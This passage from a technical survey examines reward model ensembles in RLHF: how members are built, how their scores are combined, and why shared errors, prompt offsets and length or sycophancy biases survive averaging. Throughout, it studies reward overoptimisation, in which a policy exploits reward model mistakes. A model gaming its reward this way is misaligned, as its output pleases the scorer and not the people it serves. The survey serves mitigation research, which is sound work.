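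Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter network and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. They ran PPO for 15 epochs to provoke overoptimisation. The resulting policies scored about as well on a 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward model as policies trained with three complete reward models. The shared network needed one epoch of reward model training, while each separate model was trained for three.

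This result comes from one dataset and one family of models. The standard of comparison was also modest, because the three complete models formed a finetune ensemble, the kind that brought smaller gains in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that their heads did better than Gleave and Irving's ensemble because their own prompts were more open-ended. They describe the earlier ensemble as several heads on a shared network, but Gleave and Irving had fine-tuned a complete network for each member, which makes the difference in results harder to explain.

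Linear heads on a frozen network should vary little, because the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in their weights. With a small penalty on large weights, the loss has a single minimum, which training on the same data would eventually reach from any seed. Any disagreement between such heads therefore comes from incomplete training or from directions that the data does not constrain.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate uncertainty in reward models, uses two methods to make the heads differ. Each head is a small multi-layer network instead of a linear layer, and a penalty pulls its weights towards their random starting values. The heads still agree where the preference data determines the score, because the data outweighs the penalty, but they differ where the data is uninformative, because each head stays near its own starting point.

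LoRA members can also turn out too similar. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) added a term to the training loss to make them differ more. The method stacks the members' A matrices vertically. The stack's rank ranges from r, if all N members of rank r use the same directions, to N·r, if they all use different ones. Rank is impractical to optimise directly, so the loss term instead uses the nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values) divided by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of their squares).

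For two rank-1 adapters of equal length, the ratio is 1 if their rows are identical and √2 if they are perpendicular. Rewarding a higher ratio therefore makes the adapters respond to different features of the input, but it does not guarantee different scores, because the matrices B and the scoring layers could cancel the difference. Zhai and colleagues also applied the preference loss to the members' mean score, so the loss did not require any individual member to be accurate.

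Zhai and colleagues tested ensembles of five LoRA adapters on two models. With Llama 2 7B, accuracy on held-out preferences was 68.5% for a single fully fine-tuned model, 71.0% for an ordinary LoRA ensemble and 72.0% for a diversified one. With the much smaller OPT-330M, both ensembles reached 69.7%, against 69.4% for the single model, so the diversity term made no difference. The Llama ensemble had only 1.25% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning, but computing singular values for the diversity term slowed training. A policy trained on the diversified ensemble's mean score still clearly overoptimised.

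### Dropout and a Bayesian last layer

Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero during training. If a developer leaves it on at scoring time, the same response gets a slightly different score on each run, and this variation serves as the spread. Shin and colleagues tried this with dropout in the last layer only, so the earlier layers need to run just once and only the last layer is rerun with new random selections.

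*RewardUQ* includes a version for models trained with DPO, where the policy itself implies a reward. This reward is λ times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model, plus an offset that depends on the prompt. Dropout before the final layer varies those probabilities, and each dropout mask requires another calculation over the vocabulary for every token. The policy and the reference model, both large networks, must be in memory.

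A Bayesian last layer replaces separate members with a formula. The network is frozen and represents each response as a vector z, and a single linear head turns z into a score. Instead of training several heads, the method approximates the range of head weights that are compatible with the data by a normal distribution. In the simplified form that *RewardUQ* uses, the spread for a response is

u(z) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + Σ(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

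The sum runs over the training pairs, with z⁺ for the preferred response and z⁻ for the rejected one. Suppose λ = 1 and the squared differences between paired responses add up to 99 along one direction in representation space that is unrelated to the others. A response whose representation is one unit long in that direction then has a spread of 1/√100 = 0.1. If no pair differed in that direction, the spread would be 1. The score is therefore most uncertain for features that never differed within a training pair, provided that the frozen network represents those features.

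*RewardUQ* compared small multi-layer heads, LoRA adapters, dropout and the Bayesian layer on models from the Qwen 3 family. It rated each design on whether its predictions were correct and whether it was confident in the correct ones. No design was best in every case, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of design. The multi-layer heads and the Bayesian layer, which keep the network frozen, benefited greatly from starting with a Skywork reward model, which its developers had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They did worse than LoRA and dropout when they started from an ordinary language model.

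A specialised starting model improves the representation that all the members use, but every member also inherits that model's mistakes. *RewardUQ* did not train policies against its reward models, so it did not test whether a policy would exploit those mistakes.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

Weight averaging merges several trained reward models into one, so that scoring costs no more than with a single model. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, proceed in three steps:

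1. They take a language model that has learned to imitate good answers, and train a scoring layer on top of it while the rest stays frozen. This gives every member the same sensible start.
2. They fine-tune M copies on the same preference data, with different data orders, learning rates and dropout rates. In one variant the copies start from different checkpoints of the same earlier training run.
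3. They average the M models' weights, number by number, and use the result as the reward model.

Averaging the weights of two arbitrary neural networks usually produces a network that works poorly. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, so averaging them can mix unrelated units. Fine-tuning both from the same pretrained model avoids this, because the weights move only a short distance and the units keep their roles. Ramé and colleagues found that a weighted average of two such models had an accuracy at least as high as the same weighted average of their individual accuracies. This property, called linear mode connectivity, has been observed in experiments but not proved in general.

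When the models are close together, averaging their weights is nearly the same as averaging their scores. Write φ̄ for the average weights and δ_i for model i's difference from them. To first order,

score with weights φ̄ + δ_i ≈ score with weights φ̄ + δ_i·(gradient at φ̄)

The δ_i add up to zero, so the gradient terms cancel and the mean of the M scores is approximately the score of the averaged model.

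The two methods differ in how much they reduce the effect of features that only some of the models learned. In Ramé and colleagues' simplified two-layer model, a feature affects the score only if the first layer detects it and the second layer uses it. If one of five models learned a spurious feature, averaging scores leaves 1/5 of the feature's effect on the score. Averaging weights reduces both the detection and the use to a fifth, which leaves 1/25. A feature that all five models learned keeps its full effect either way. In terms of the earlier split, weight averaging reduces the members' own errors u_j more than score averaging does, but it leaves the shared error c unchanged.

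Averaging weights should help when some comparisons are mislabelled, since different runs memorise different mistakes. Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels in a summarisation dataset and compared averaging weights with averaging scores. The model with averaged weights reproduced fewer of the flipped labels. It was slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training pairs, but up to about two percentage points more accurate on summaries from new policies.

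The effect on trained policies looks larger. A policy trained with the averaged weights of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single model. The language model that labelled the training data also judged these comparisons, so they favour policies that match its preferences, including any odd ones. Ramé and colleagues tested averaged scores with only two members, to limit computation. Weight averaging did better at that size, but the experiments don't show how averaging the weights of six models compares with a conventional ensemble of six. Overoptimisation still set in eventually. Averaging ten models delayed it without raising the peak, possibly because the extra four were less accurate.

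The method has two drawbacks. The merged model gives only one score, so developers can't measure disagreement unless they also keep and run the original models. It can also merge only models from the same pretraining run, which rules out the more valuable diversity that Eisenstein and colleagues found between pretraining runs.

### Repeated judgements and panels of different models

Some newer reward models write out a judgement before giving a score, and sampling several judgements produces a kind of ensemble. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, which writes principles for judging the responses, then critiques and scores the responses. Its developers sample up to 32 judgements and combine the scores by voting. Because some critiques are poor, they also trained a second model to rate the judgements, and only the better-rated half count in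 the vote.

All the votes come from the same weights, so voting reduces the randomness of individual judgements but doesn't correct mistakes the model makes consistently. Scoring also takes a lot of computation. If each judgement is 500 tokens long, 32 votes require generating 16,000 tokens to assess one set of responses, though the samples can run in parallel and need only one copy of the model.

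*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) deliberately makes ensemble members differ in order to represent differences between people. If 70% of annotators prefer one answer, reward models carrying about 70% of the ensemble's weight should prefer it too. The procedure adds one reward model at a time, each chosen to reduce the remaining mismatch with the annotators' votes. When the resulting models ranked 100 responses to each of 50 new prompts, their rankings clearly differed. Treating this disagreement as error and averaging it away would defeat the purpose of the ensemble.

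Few developers can pretrain five large models, but many can use models that other companies have already pretrained. Measurements show that these models share many errors, although one might expect their differences in architecture, data and training to make a panel of them more diverse than any pretrain ensemble.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula given earlier, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and five of them were already equivalent to about 2. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

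The panel's majority vote was correct on 72.0% of the questions, about the same as the best single model's 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best single model was more accurate than the panel, at 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. More sophisticated vote weighting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even when the method had access to the correct answers.

The calculation may overstate how much error the models share. People often disagree about these questions, and if several models adopt a reasonable minority reading, it is counted as a shared mistake. But Kohli also tested the panel on pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and again found the equivalent of two independent votes.

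The choice of members matters as well as their number. In the main test, correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The two least correlated models were equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, while the full panel was equivalent to 2.2 and cost more than four times as much. This comparison doesn't account for each model's accuracy, and a pair chosen for low correlation on one dataset may be less independent on another.

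Better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. The rate was higher for more accurate models and for models with the same developer or base architecture. The paper acknowledges that more accurate models may favour wrong options that are closer to the truth, which could explain part of the link with accuracy.

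*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an extreme case, in which models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. This is weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that the panel collectively knows the answers, because 15 independent random guessers would reach 98.7% on questions with four options.

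*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a still higher correlation, averaging 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. At that level, three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. This figure probably overstates how similar the models' errors would be when judging responses, because even ideal forecasters all miss in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

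*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* notes that correlations between pairs of reward models do not determine how often all the members of an ensemble fail together. Two ensembles with the same average correlation can differ greatly in how many responses fool every member, and optimisation will exploit those responses.

A developer who replaces the panel with the best single model, as the results for voting might suggest, needs to be able to tell which model is best. For reward models, test accuracy is an unreliable guide. In one of Ramé and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, the reward model with the second-highest accuracy on unfamiliar summaries selected better outputs than the one with the highest.

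## Rules for combining the members' scores

An ensemble of reward models needs an aggregation rule, a formula that combines the members' scores into one reward. One option is the mean. Other rules lower the reward when members disagree, because a response that only some reward models rate highly may have scored well because of those models' mistakes.

### Five rules and one choice

Suppose that k members give one response the scores r_1 to r_k. The usual rules are:

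- mean: m = (r_1 + … + r_k)/k
- median: the middle score when the scores are in order
- minimum: the lowest score
- variance penalty: m − λ·v, where v is the average of (r_j − m)² over the members
- standard deviation penalty: m − √v

The last three are pessimistic. Many papers call the minimum "worst-case optimisation" and the variance penalty "uncertainty-weighted optimisation".

Let five members score two candidates. Response A gets 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8. Response B gets 3.0, 2.8, 2.9, 0.2 and −0.9.

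| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.60 | B |
| Median | 1.00 | 2.80 | B |
| Minimum | 0.80 | −0.90 | A |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.27 | A |
| Standard deviation penalty | 0.86 | −0.03 | A |

The scores alone don't show which choice is right. The pessimistic rules avoid a bad response if three members scored B too high because of some superficial feature, but they reject a response that is almost two points better if the other two members scored B too low.

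The variance penalty switches from B to A once λ exceeds 0.23. That threshold depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. Dividing all ten scores by three would change the penalty's choice at λ = 0.5 from A to B, but would not change the other four rules' choices. A value of λ that works for one ensemble may therefore be wrong for another whose scores are more spread out.

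No rule helps when all the members make the same mistake. Suppose a third response should get the same scores as A, but every member overrates it by two points. Its scores are 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.2 and 2.8, and all five rules rank it above both A and B. Adding the same amount to every member's score raises the result of each rule by that amount and leaves the spread unchanged.

### Removing prompt offsets

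Every rule except the mean can also go wrong because of prompt offsets, the constants that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves undetermined. Suppose the first member scores every response to this prompt five points lower than before. It still scores B two points higher than A, and its training loss is the same.

| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.00 | 0.60 | B |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.20 | A |
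| Minimum | −4.00 | −2.00 | B |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | −2.01 | −1.33 | B |
| Standard deviation penalty | −2.00 | −1.36 | B |

Only the mean still selects the same response as before. The first member now gives both responses their lowest scores, so the minimum uses only that member's scores. The variance for A has risen from 0.02 to 4.02, although the members agree about A as much as before.

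A member can have the right average across a whole dataset and still score too low on one prompt, so standardising each member's scores across the dataset does not remove these per-prompt offsets. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that, for a given prompt, the expected variance between members is the variance of their offsets plus the variance from errors on individual responses. If one of five members has an offset of −5 and the others have none, the offsets add 4 to the expected variance.

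To remove the offsets during training, Eisenstein and colleagues use the centring penalty mentioned earlier. The full loss is

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) + η·(r(winner) + r(loser))²

They set η to 0.01. Their paper prints the term with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, which would push scores away from zero, so it must be meant as a penalty. The first part of the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, and the second only on their sum. A flexible enough model can therefore bring the sum to zero without changing any preference, and a small η is enough because the first part does not oppose the change. For example, a pair with scores of 11.5 and 10.3 becomes 0.6 and −0.6.

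Centring makes the scores for each pair of answers average zero, whether both answers are poor or both are excellent, so scores still can't be compared between prompts. On new prompts, the centring holds only as well as the reward model generalises. Subtracting each member's score for a baseline response to the same prompt removes that member's offset for the prompt exactly.

### The price of pessimism

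Pessimistic rules can make comparisons less accurate even without offsets. Suppose five members' errors are independent and normally distributed with variance 1 on every candidate. Disagreement among members then doesn't help identify overrated candidates, and any rule other than the mean only adds noise to the comparison.

| Rule | Variance of the error in the combined score |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 |
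| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Median | 0.29 |
| Standard deviation penalty | 0.29 |
| Minimum | 0.45 |

The minimum of five scores is about as noisy as the mean of two. It is also 1.16 points too low on average, but the bias is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't change which one is chosen.

Pessimism helps when members disagree more about some candidates than others and the candidates they disagree about most have large errors. If each member's error on a response has a standard deviation of 2, a single member overrates the response by more than one point 31% of the time, and the mean of five members does so 13% of the time. The minimum does so only when all five members overrate the response by that much, which happens 0.3% of the time.

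The difference is larger with heavy-tailed errors, as in the earlier example where the chance of an error above x is x^(−3). One member then overrates a response by more than 10 points once in 1,000 cases, and the mean of five does so once in 25,000. The median does so only when at least three members do, which happens about once in 100 million cases. The minimum is even less likely to overrate a response, but if the errors have an equally heavy lower tail, it underrates a response by more than 10 points about once in 200 cases. The median resists extreme errors in both directions. All these figures assume that members err independently.

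Coste and colleagues argue that the minimum prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one member does not overrate the response. With offsets removed, the minimum never exceeds the response's true quality, so a policy's average reward is a lower bound on its average true quality. But the minimum can still rank responses badly. If one member badly underrates excellent responses, the policy will learn to avoid them, even though the bound still holds.

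### Why two sets of experiments disagree

The strongest evidence for pessimistic rules comes from Coste and colleagues. They trained reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters from Pythia, an open family of language models, to guide a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the training pairs and graded the results. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data, differing only in random seed. They ran the experiments once with clean labels and once with a quarter of the labels flipped.

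In best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates and 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensembles improved on the average single model's final gold score by about 30% when labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all gave gains of about this size. With noisy labels, though, the gold score eventually declined when the mean was used, but not when either of the pessimistic rules (the minimum and the variance penalty) was used.

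In PPO without a KL penalty, pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the policy's final gold score. The combination of a pessimistic rule and a small KL penalty still prevented overoptimisation when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000.

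Disagreement between the members may explain this. With noisy labels, the variance between the members' scores on the policy's outputs grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. So the mean allowed the policy to drift towards responses that the members disagreed about, and the penalty largely prevented this.

Coste and colleagues also counted how often each final policy beat policies based on single reward models, according to the gold model. These are the results with noisy labels:

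| Method and reward model size | Mean | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The choice of rule mattered much more in PPO than in best-of-n sampling. With the smallest reward models, optimizing the mean score with PPO was hardly better than optimizing a single model's score.

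Answers with higher gold scores could still be false. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model named the right airport, then repeated many times that it was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty gave a more varied answer but put the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is much closer and to the south.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences instead of a gold model's labels and reached a different conclusion. They found that the minimum did worse overall and that the mean was usually the best rule or close to it. The table gives best-of-n win rates, again judged by T5-XXL, for their pretrain ensembles, with 64 candidates for summaries and 32 for dialogue.

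| Task and model size | Single | Mean | Median | Minimum | Standard deviation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, base | 68.5% | 72.1% | 71.5% | 72.7% | 73.1% |
| Summaries, XL | 85.3% | 90.0% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 89.5% |
| Dialogue, base | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.1% | 74.8% |
| Dialogue, XL | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% | 79.7% |

Every rule beat a single model, but with XL reward models the minimum gained about a third less than the mean on summaries and almost two thirds less on dialogue. The two pessimistic rules did best only on summaries with the smallest models. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance is a bigger problem in that setting.

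No combining rule is consistently best in their reinforcement learning results. The earlier comparison of finetune and pretrain ensembles, on dialogue with base-size reward models and a weak KL penalty, used the mean. Replacing the mean with the standard deviation penalty raised the finetune ensemble's final score from 0.04 to 0.24 but lowered the pretrain ensemble's from 1.22 to 0.64. In this case, how the members were made mattered more than how their scores were combined.

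Several differences between the two studies could explain the disagreement:

- **Strength of optimisation.** Best-of-12,500 allows a KL divergence of up to 8.4 nats, compared with 3.2 for best-of-64 and 2.5 for best-of-32. Weak optimisation may never reach the responses on which pessimism helps.
- **Type of error.** Randomly flipped labels push separate training runs towards different mistakes, as Ramé and colleagues' experiment with flipped labels suggests, and disagreement can reveal those. Human preferences also contain consistent biases that every member can learn.
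- **Strength of the reward models.** Most of Coste and colleagues' results come from reward models with 44 million parameters, a fifth of the size of Eisenstein and colleagues' smallest.
- **Form of the penalty.** A standard deviation of 0.3 costs a response 0.3 points under one study's rule and 0.045 under the other's. The two penalties are equal only at a standard deviation of 2, so the standard deviation penalty is much harsher on small, everyday disagreements.
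- **Length of training.** Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence at every KL weight. They point out that Coste and colleagues compared policies partway through training, when a policy may not yet have earned all the reward available at its KL divergence.

The strength of optimisation probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results, since the rules Coste and colleagues tested barely differed in best-of-n win rates at 44 million parameters but differed clearly in PPO. But Eisenstein and colleagues also ran PPO, at high KL divergences, and pessimism didn't reliably do better. Both studies varied reward model size and the strength of optimisation. Neither compared human labels with a gold model's, or one form of penalty with the other. Eisenstein and colleagues have released their 15 pretrained models, so another group could rerun the best-of-n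 comparison with thousands of candidates to test the effect of optimisation strength separately from the other explanations.

A more recent comparison, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found almost no difference between rules. It applied six of them to the school mathematics experiment described earlier, which had 120 test problems. The mean picked a correct answer for 12 problems. The minimum, a variance-type penalty and covariance weighting, which gives more weight to members whose errors are small and unlike the others', each picked 13. A method designed to model the judges' shared biases picked 11, and the best single judge picked 9. A difference of one problem in 120 is too small to justify preferring one rule over another.

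The rules did differ in how much they overstated the quality of the answers they picked. All the alternatives to the mean, except covariance weighting, overstated it more than the mean did. That fits the calculation above, in which departing from the mean makes the combined score noisier.

If two members have independent errors with variances of 1 and 4, covariance weighting gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The combined error then has a variance of 0.8, compared with 1.25 for the plain mean. Estimating these weights requires some responses of known quality.

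### One formula for three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single formula. They imagine an adversary who wants the reward to be low and can choose how much weight each member gets. Moving away from equal weights costs the adversary α times the KL divergence from equal weights. The combined reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

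reward = minimum over weights q of [Σ q_j·r_j + α·Σ q_j·log(k·q_j)]

Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero, subject to the weights adding up to one, gives

q_j = exp(−r_j/α) / (k·C), where C is the average of exp(−r_j/α) over the members

So log(k·q_j) equals −r_j/α − log C. Substituting this into the total makes r_j + α·log(k·q_j) equal to −α·log C for every member, and the weighted average of a constant is that constant. The result is

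reward = −α·log E[exp(−r/α)]

where E is the average over members.

When α is very large, the adversary can't afford to move the weights and the reward is the mean. When α is close to zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score and the reward is the minimum. In between, expanding the logarithm gives

reward = m − v/(2α) + (terms that depend on skewness and higher moments)

The first two terms are the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2α). They are exact if the possible rewards follow a normal distribution. Response B shows how well they do otherwise:

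| α | Exact formula | Variance penalty, λ = 1/(2α) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.46 | 1.47 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | −0.74 | −11.7 |
| 0.01 | −0.88 | −131.4 |

At α = 1, the adversary puts 71% of the weight on the member that scored B at −0.9. As α shrinks, the exact formula's value approaches −0.9 but never falls below it, while the variance-penalized score falls far below the lowest score from any member. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the members could give such a value.

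Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of members is too few to estimate the higher terms. They also set α equal to β, the weight of the KL penalty in policy training, which fixes λ at 1/(2β), so it needs no tuning. But β controls how far the policy may move from the reference model, while α reflects how much the developer distrusts the reward models. They acknowledge that the two "need not coincide" and say they equate them for simplicity.

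With the KL weight of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, the default would be λ = 50, a hundred times the 0.5 they used. Response A, whose five scores all lie between 0.8 and 1.2, would then get a reward of zero, while the exact formula would give it 0.82.

Such a large λ also magnifies errors in the estimated variance. If scores are normally distributed, a variance estimated from k members has a relative standard error of √(2/(k − 1)), which is 71% for five members. Reducing it to 10% would take 201 members. If the true variance for a response is 0.02 and λ = 50, the penalty should be one point, but an estimate from five members would typically put it off by 0.7 points in either direction.

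A different starting point gives the opposite advice. Hahami and colleagues show that if one treats training as Bayesian inference, with exp(r/β) as the probability that a response counts as optimal, uncertainty raises the reward:

reward = β·log E[exp(r/β)]

At β = 1 this gives response B 2.42 points, compared with 0.37 under the pessimistic version. The pessimism therefore comes from the adversary in the derivation, not from uncertainty alone. A developer who wants to maximise the expected value of the usual training objective should use the expected reward, because that objective is linear in the reward. Using a lower value requires either a special aversion to bad outcomes or evidence that the members' mean is too high for the responses that optimisation selects. The winner's curse provides some evidence that the mean is too high for those responses.

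The formula works for any distribution of rewards, not just an ensemble's scores. *RewardUQ* notes that some reward models predict a mean and a variance for each response, and that this variance captures noise in the preferences. Penalising this variance would discourage answers that people disagree about, even when the reward model has learned exactly how they disagree.

Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments. They take the success of the variance penalty as a sign that real ensembles' scores are fairly symmetric, but Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked, so the penalty's success is weak evidence about the exact shape of the distribution. The derivation is most useful for showing what each rule assumes, and it gives little reason to adopt λ = 1/(2β).

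### Weighting the KL penalty by uncertainty

A developer can also leave the reward alone and make it more costly for the policy to move towards uncertain responses. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, multiply the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its scores. If r̂ is the estimated reward and σ² its variance, the objective is

maximise: average of r̂(x, y) − β·average of σ²(x, y)·log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))

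They state that the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(r̂/(βσ²)), and compare the ratio of reward to variance to the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to adjust returns for risk. This solution isn't exact. The proof divides the whole objective by σ², although σ² differs between responses. The correct optimum is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·exp((r̂(x, y) − μ)/(βσ²(x, y)) − 1)

with μ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one.

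The difference matters because of prompt offsets. Suppose A and B are the only responses, start out equally likely, and have the means and variances from the first example. With β = 1, the ordinary KL penalty would give B a probability of 65%. The variance-weighted penalty would give it 23%, because B's variance is much larger. The published formula would give it almost zero. If every score were two points lower, the published formula would give B nearly 100%, while the correct optimum would stay at 23%. The PPO experiments optimise a weighted penalty directly, so this mistake doesn't affect them.

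Banerjee and Gopalan also prove that taking variance into account makes a policy less likely to be worse than the reference model. The theorem assumes that reward errors are normally distributed, average zero, and are independent across responses, so it excludes the shared errors that cause the most trouble. It also uses a simpler quadratic penalty, and the proof doesn't require the policy's probabilities to be positive or add up to one.

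Their experiment used ten scoring heads on a frozen 2-billion-parameter model and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews by up to ten tokens. They trained 40 policies with each method, adjusted β so that both moved equally far from the reference model, and had a larger reward model grade the results:

| | Average score | Variance between policies |
|---|---|---|
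| Reference model | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Uncertainty-weighted penalty | 0.22 | 0.012 |

The weighted penalty made results more consistent but kept only a fifth of the improvement. It may not have reduced the risk it was meant to reduce. If the policies' scores were roughly normally distributed, about 39% of policies trained with the weighted penalty would score below the reference model's average, compared with 27% of policies trained with ordinary PPO.

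Banerjee and colleagues got a better result in a follow-up, where they trained 80 GPT-2 policies with each method, using the mean of the ten heads as the reward. The average score was 0.34 with the weighted penalty and 0.31 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the penalty reduced the variance from 0.076 to 0.012 and the share of policies worse than the reference model from 29% to 5%.

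It is less clear that the method worked by handling errors in the reward model. All 80 policies in each group used the same ten heads, so they differed because of randomness in PPO, not because of the reward. The weighted penalty may also have been stronger overall, which would hold policies closer to the reference model and so make them more alike. The variance between heads was above 3 for most responses, so weighting by it would more than triple the typical penalty unless the coefficients were adjusted to compensate.

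The follow-up also tested two newer policy models, with rewards from a prompted language model instead of an ensemble. The language model gave each text a range of scores for its aesthetic value, and training used a random reward from that range. The weighted penalty lowered the risk in all six combinations, by 5 to 29 percentage points. But Banerjee and colleagues defined the true reward as the middle of the range, so the errors were unbiased by construction and the ranges gave their exact size, neither of which is guaranteed with a real ensemble.

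Other researchers try to get the benefit of pessimism from a single reward model. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the fact that GRPO-style training makes a response more likely if it scores above the average for its prompt and less likely if it scores below. They calculate how much the weights of the reward model's scoring layer would have to change to reverse that decision:

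radius = |score − average score| / distance between the response's representation and the average representation

The method then multiplies each response's influence on training by 1 − ε/radius, where ε sets the degree of caution. Suppose two responses both score 0.6 above average, but one's representation is 1 unit from the average and the other's is 3 units away. Their radii are 0.6/1 = 0.6 and 0.6/3 = 0.2, so with ε = 0.1 the first keeps 83% of its influence and the second keeps 50%. Any constant added to the scores of all responses to a prompt cancels out, because the method uses only differences from the average.

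Ono and colleagues report that, in most settings, their method had a higher win rate under a gold reward model than the baselines, which included an ensemble with the variance penalty. The method needs only one reward model and none of its training data. But it varies only the scoring layer, so it can't detect a mistake in the underlying representation, whereas separately trained members might at least give different scores.

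## Training reward models on comparisons between candidates

No aggregation rule can remove an error that every ensemble member shares, so developers have to address such errors in the data and losses used to train the members. Preference data consists of comparisons, which remove some kinds of error but not others.

### What a comparison cancels

Suppose a score's error is the sum of a part shared by all responses to a prompt, with variance 1, and a part specific to each response, with variance 0.25. Subtracting the scores of two candidates for the same prompt cancels the shared part, so the difference has an error variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the responses are to different prompts, nothing cancels and the variance is 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. If one response is truly better by one point and the errors are normally distributed, the worse response gets the higher score 8% of the time when the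 prompt is the same and 26% of the time when the prompts differ.

The part of a score shared by all answers to a prompt could be a reward model's offset for that prompt, or it could come from a person who rates every answer about a favourite subject generously.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) nevertheless argues for comparing responses to different prompts. Two samples from one language model for the same prompt are often about equally good, and annotators make more mistakes when the gap in quality is small. In one of the paper's examples, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly, and making the variance in quality ten times larger raises this to 84.3%. Quality also varies between prompts, so cross-prompt pairs have larger gaps on average and, under the paper's model of annotator error, more accurate labels.

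The argument assumes that annotators judge a gap of a given size equally well whether or not the prompts match. If they also make prompt-wide errors, which shift their judgments of every response to a prompt, comparing across prompts increases both the gap and the error. With the variances above, cross-prompt labels would be more accurate only if quality varied more than four times as much between prompts as within them. Asking people whether a recipe is better than a proof seems likely to produce large prompt-wide errors. Cross-prompt comparisons have the further advantage of determining the prompt offsets that same-prompt comparisons leave undetermined.

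Comparing answers to the same prompt does not cancel a reward model's general bias toward a feature such as length. If the model adds half a point per 100 words on every prompt, a 400-word answer always gets a one-point advantage over a 200-word answer. When annotators choose the longer answer more often than not, the Bradley–Terry loss trains the reward model to favor longer answers too.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured five such preferences, for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers to increase one feature at a time, then had people and four reward models choose between the versions. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. On average across the five features, having more of a feature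 correlated weakly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with a reward model's (+0.36).

The reward models' preference for lists came partly from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one of the two responses used a list, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time. All four models learned from this dataset, so an ensemble of them would probably have the same preference.

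### Rankings of more than two candidates

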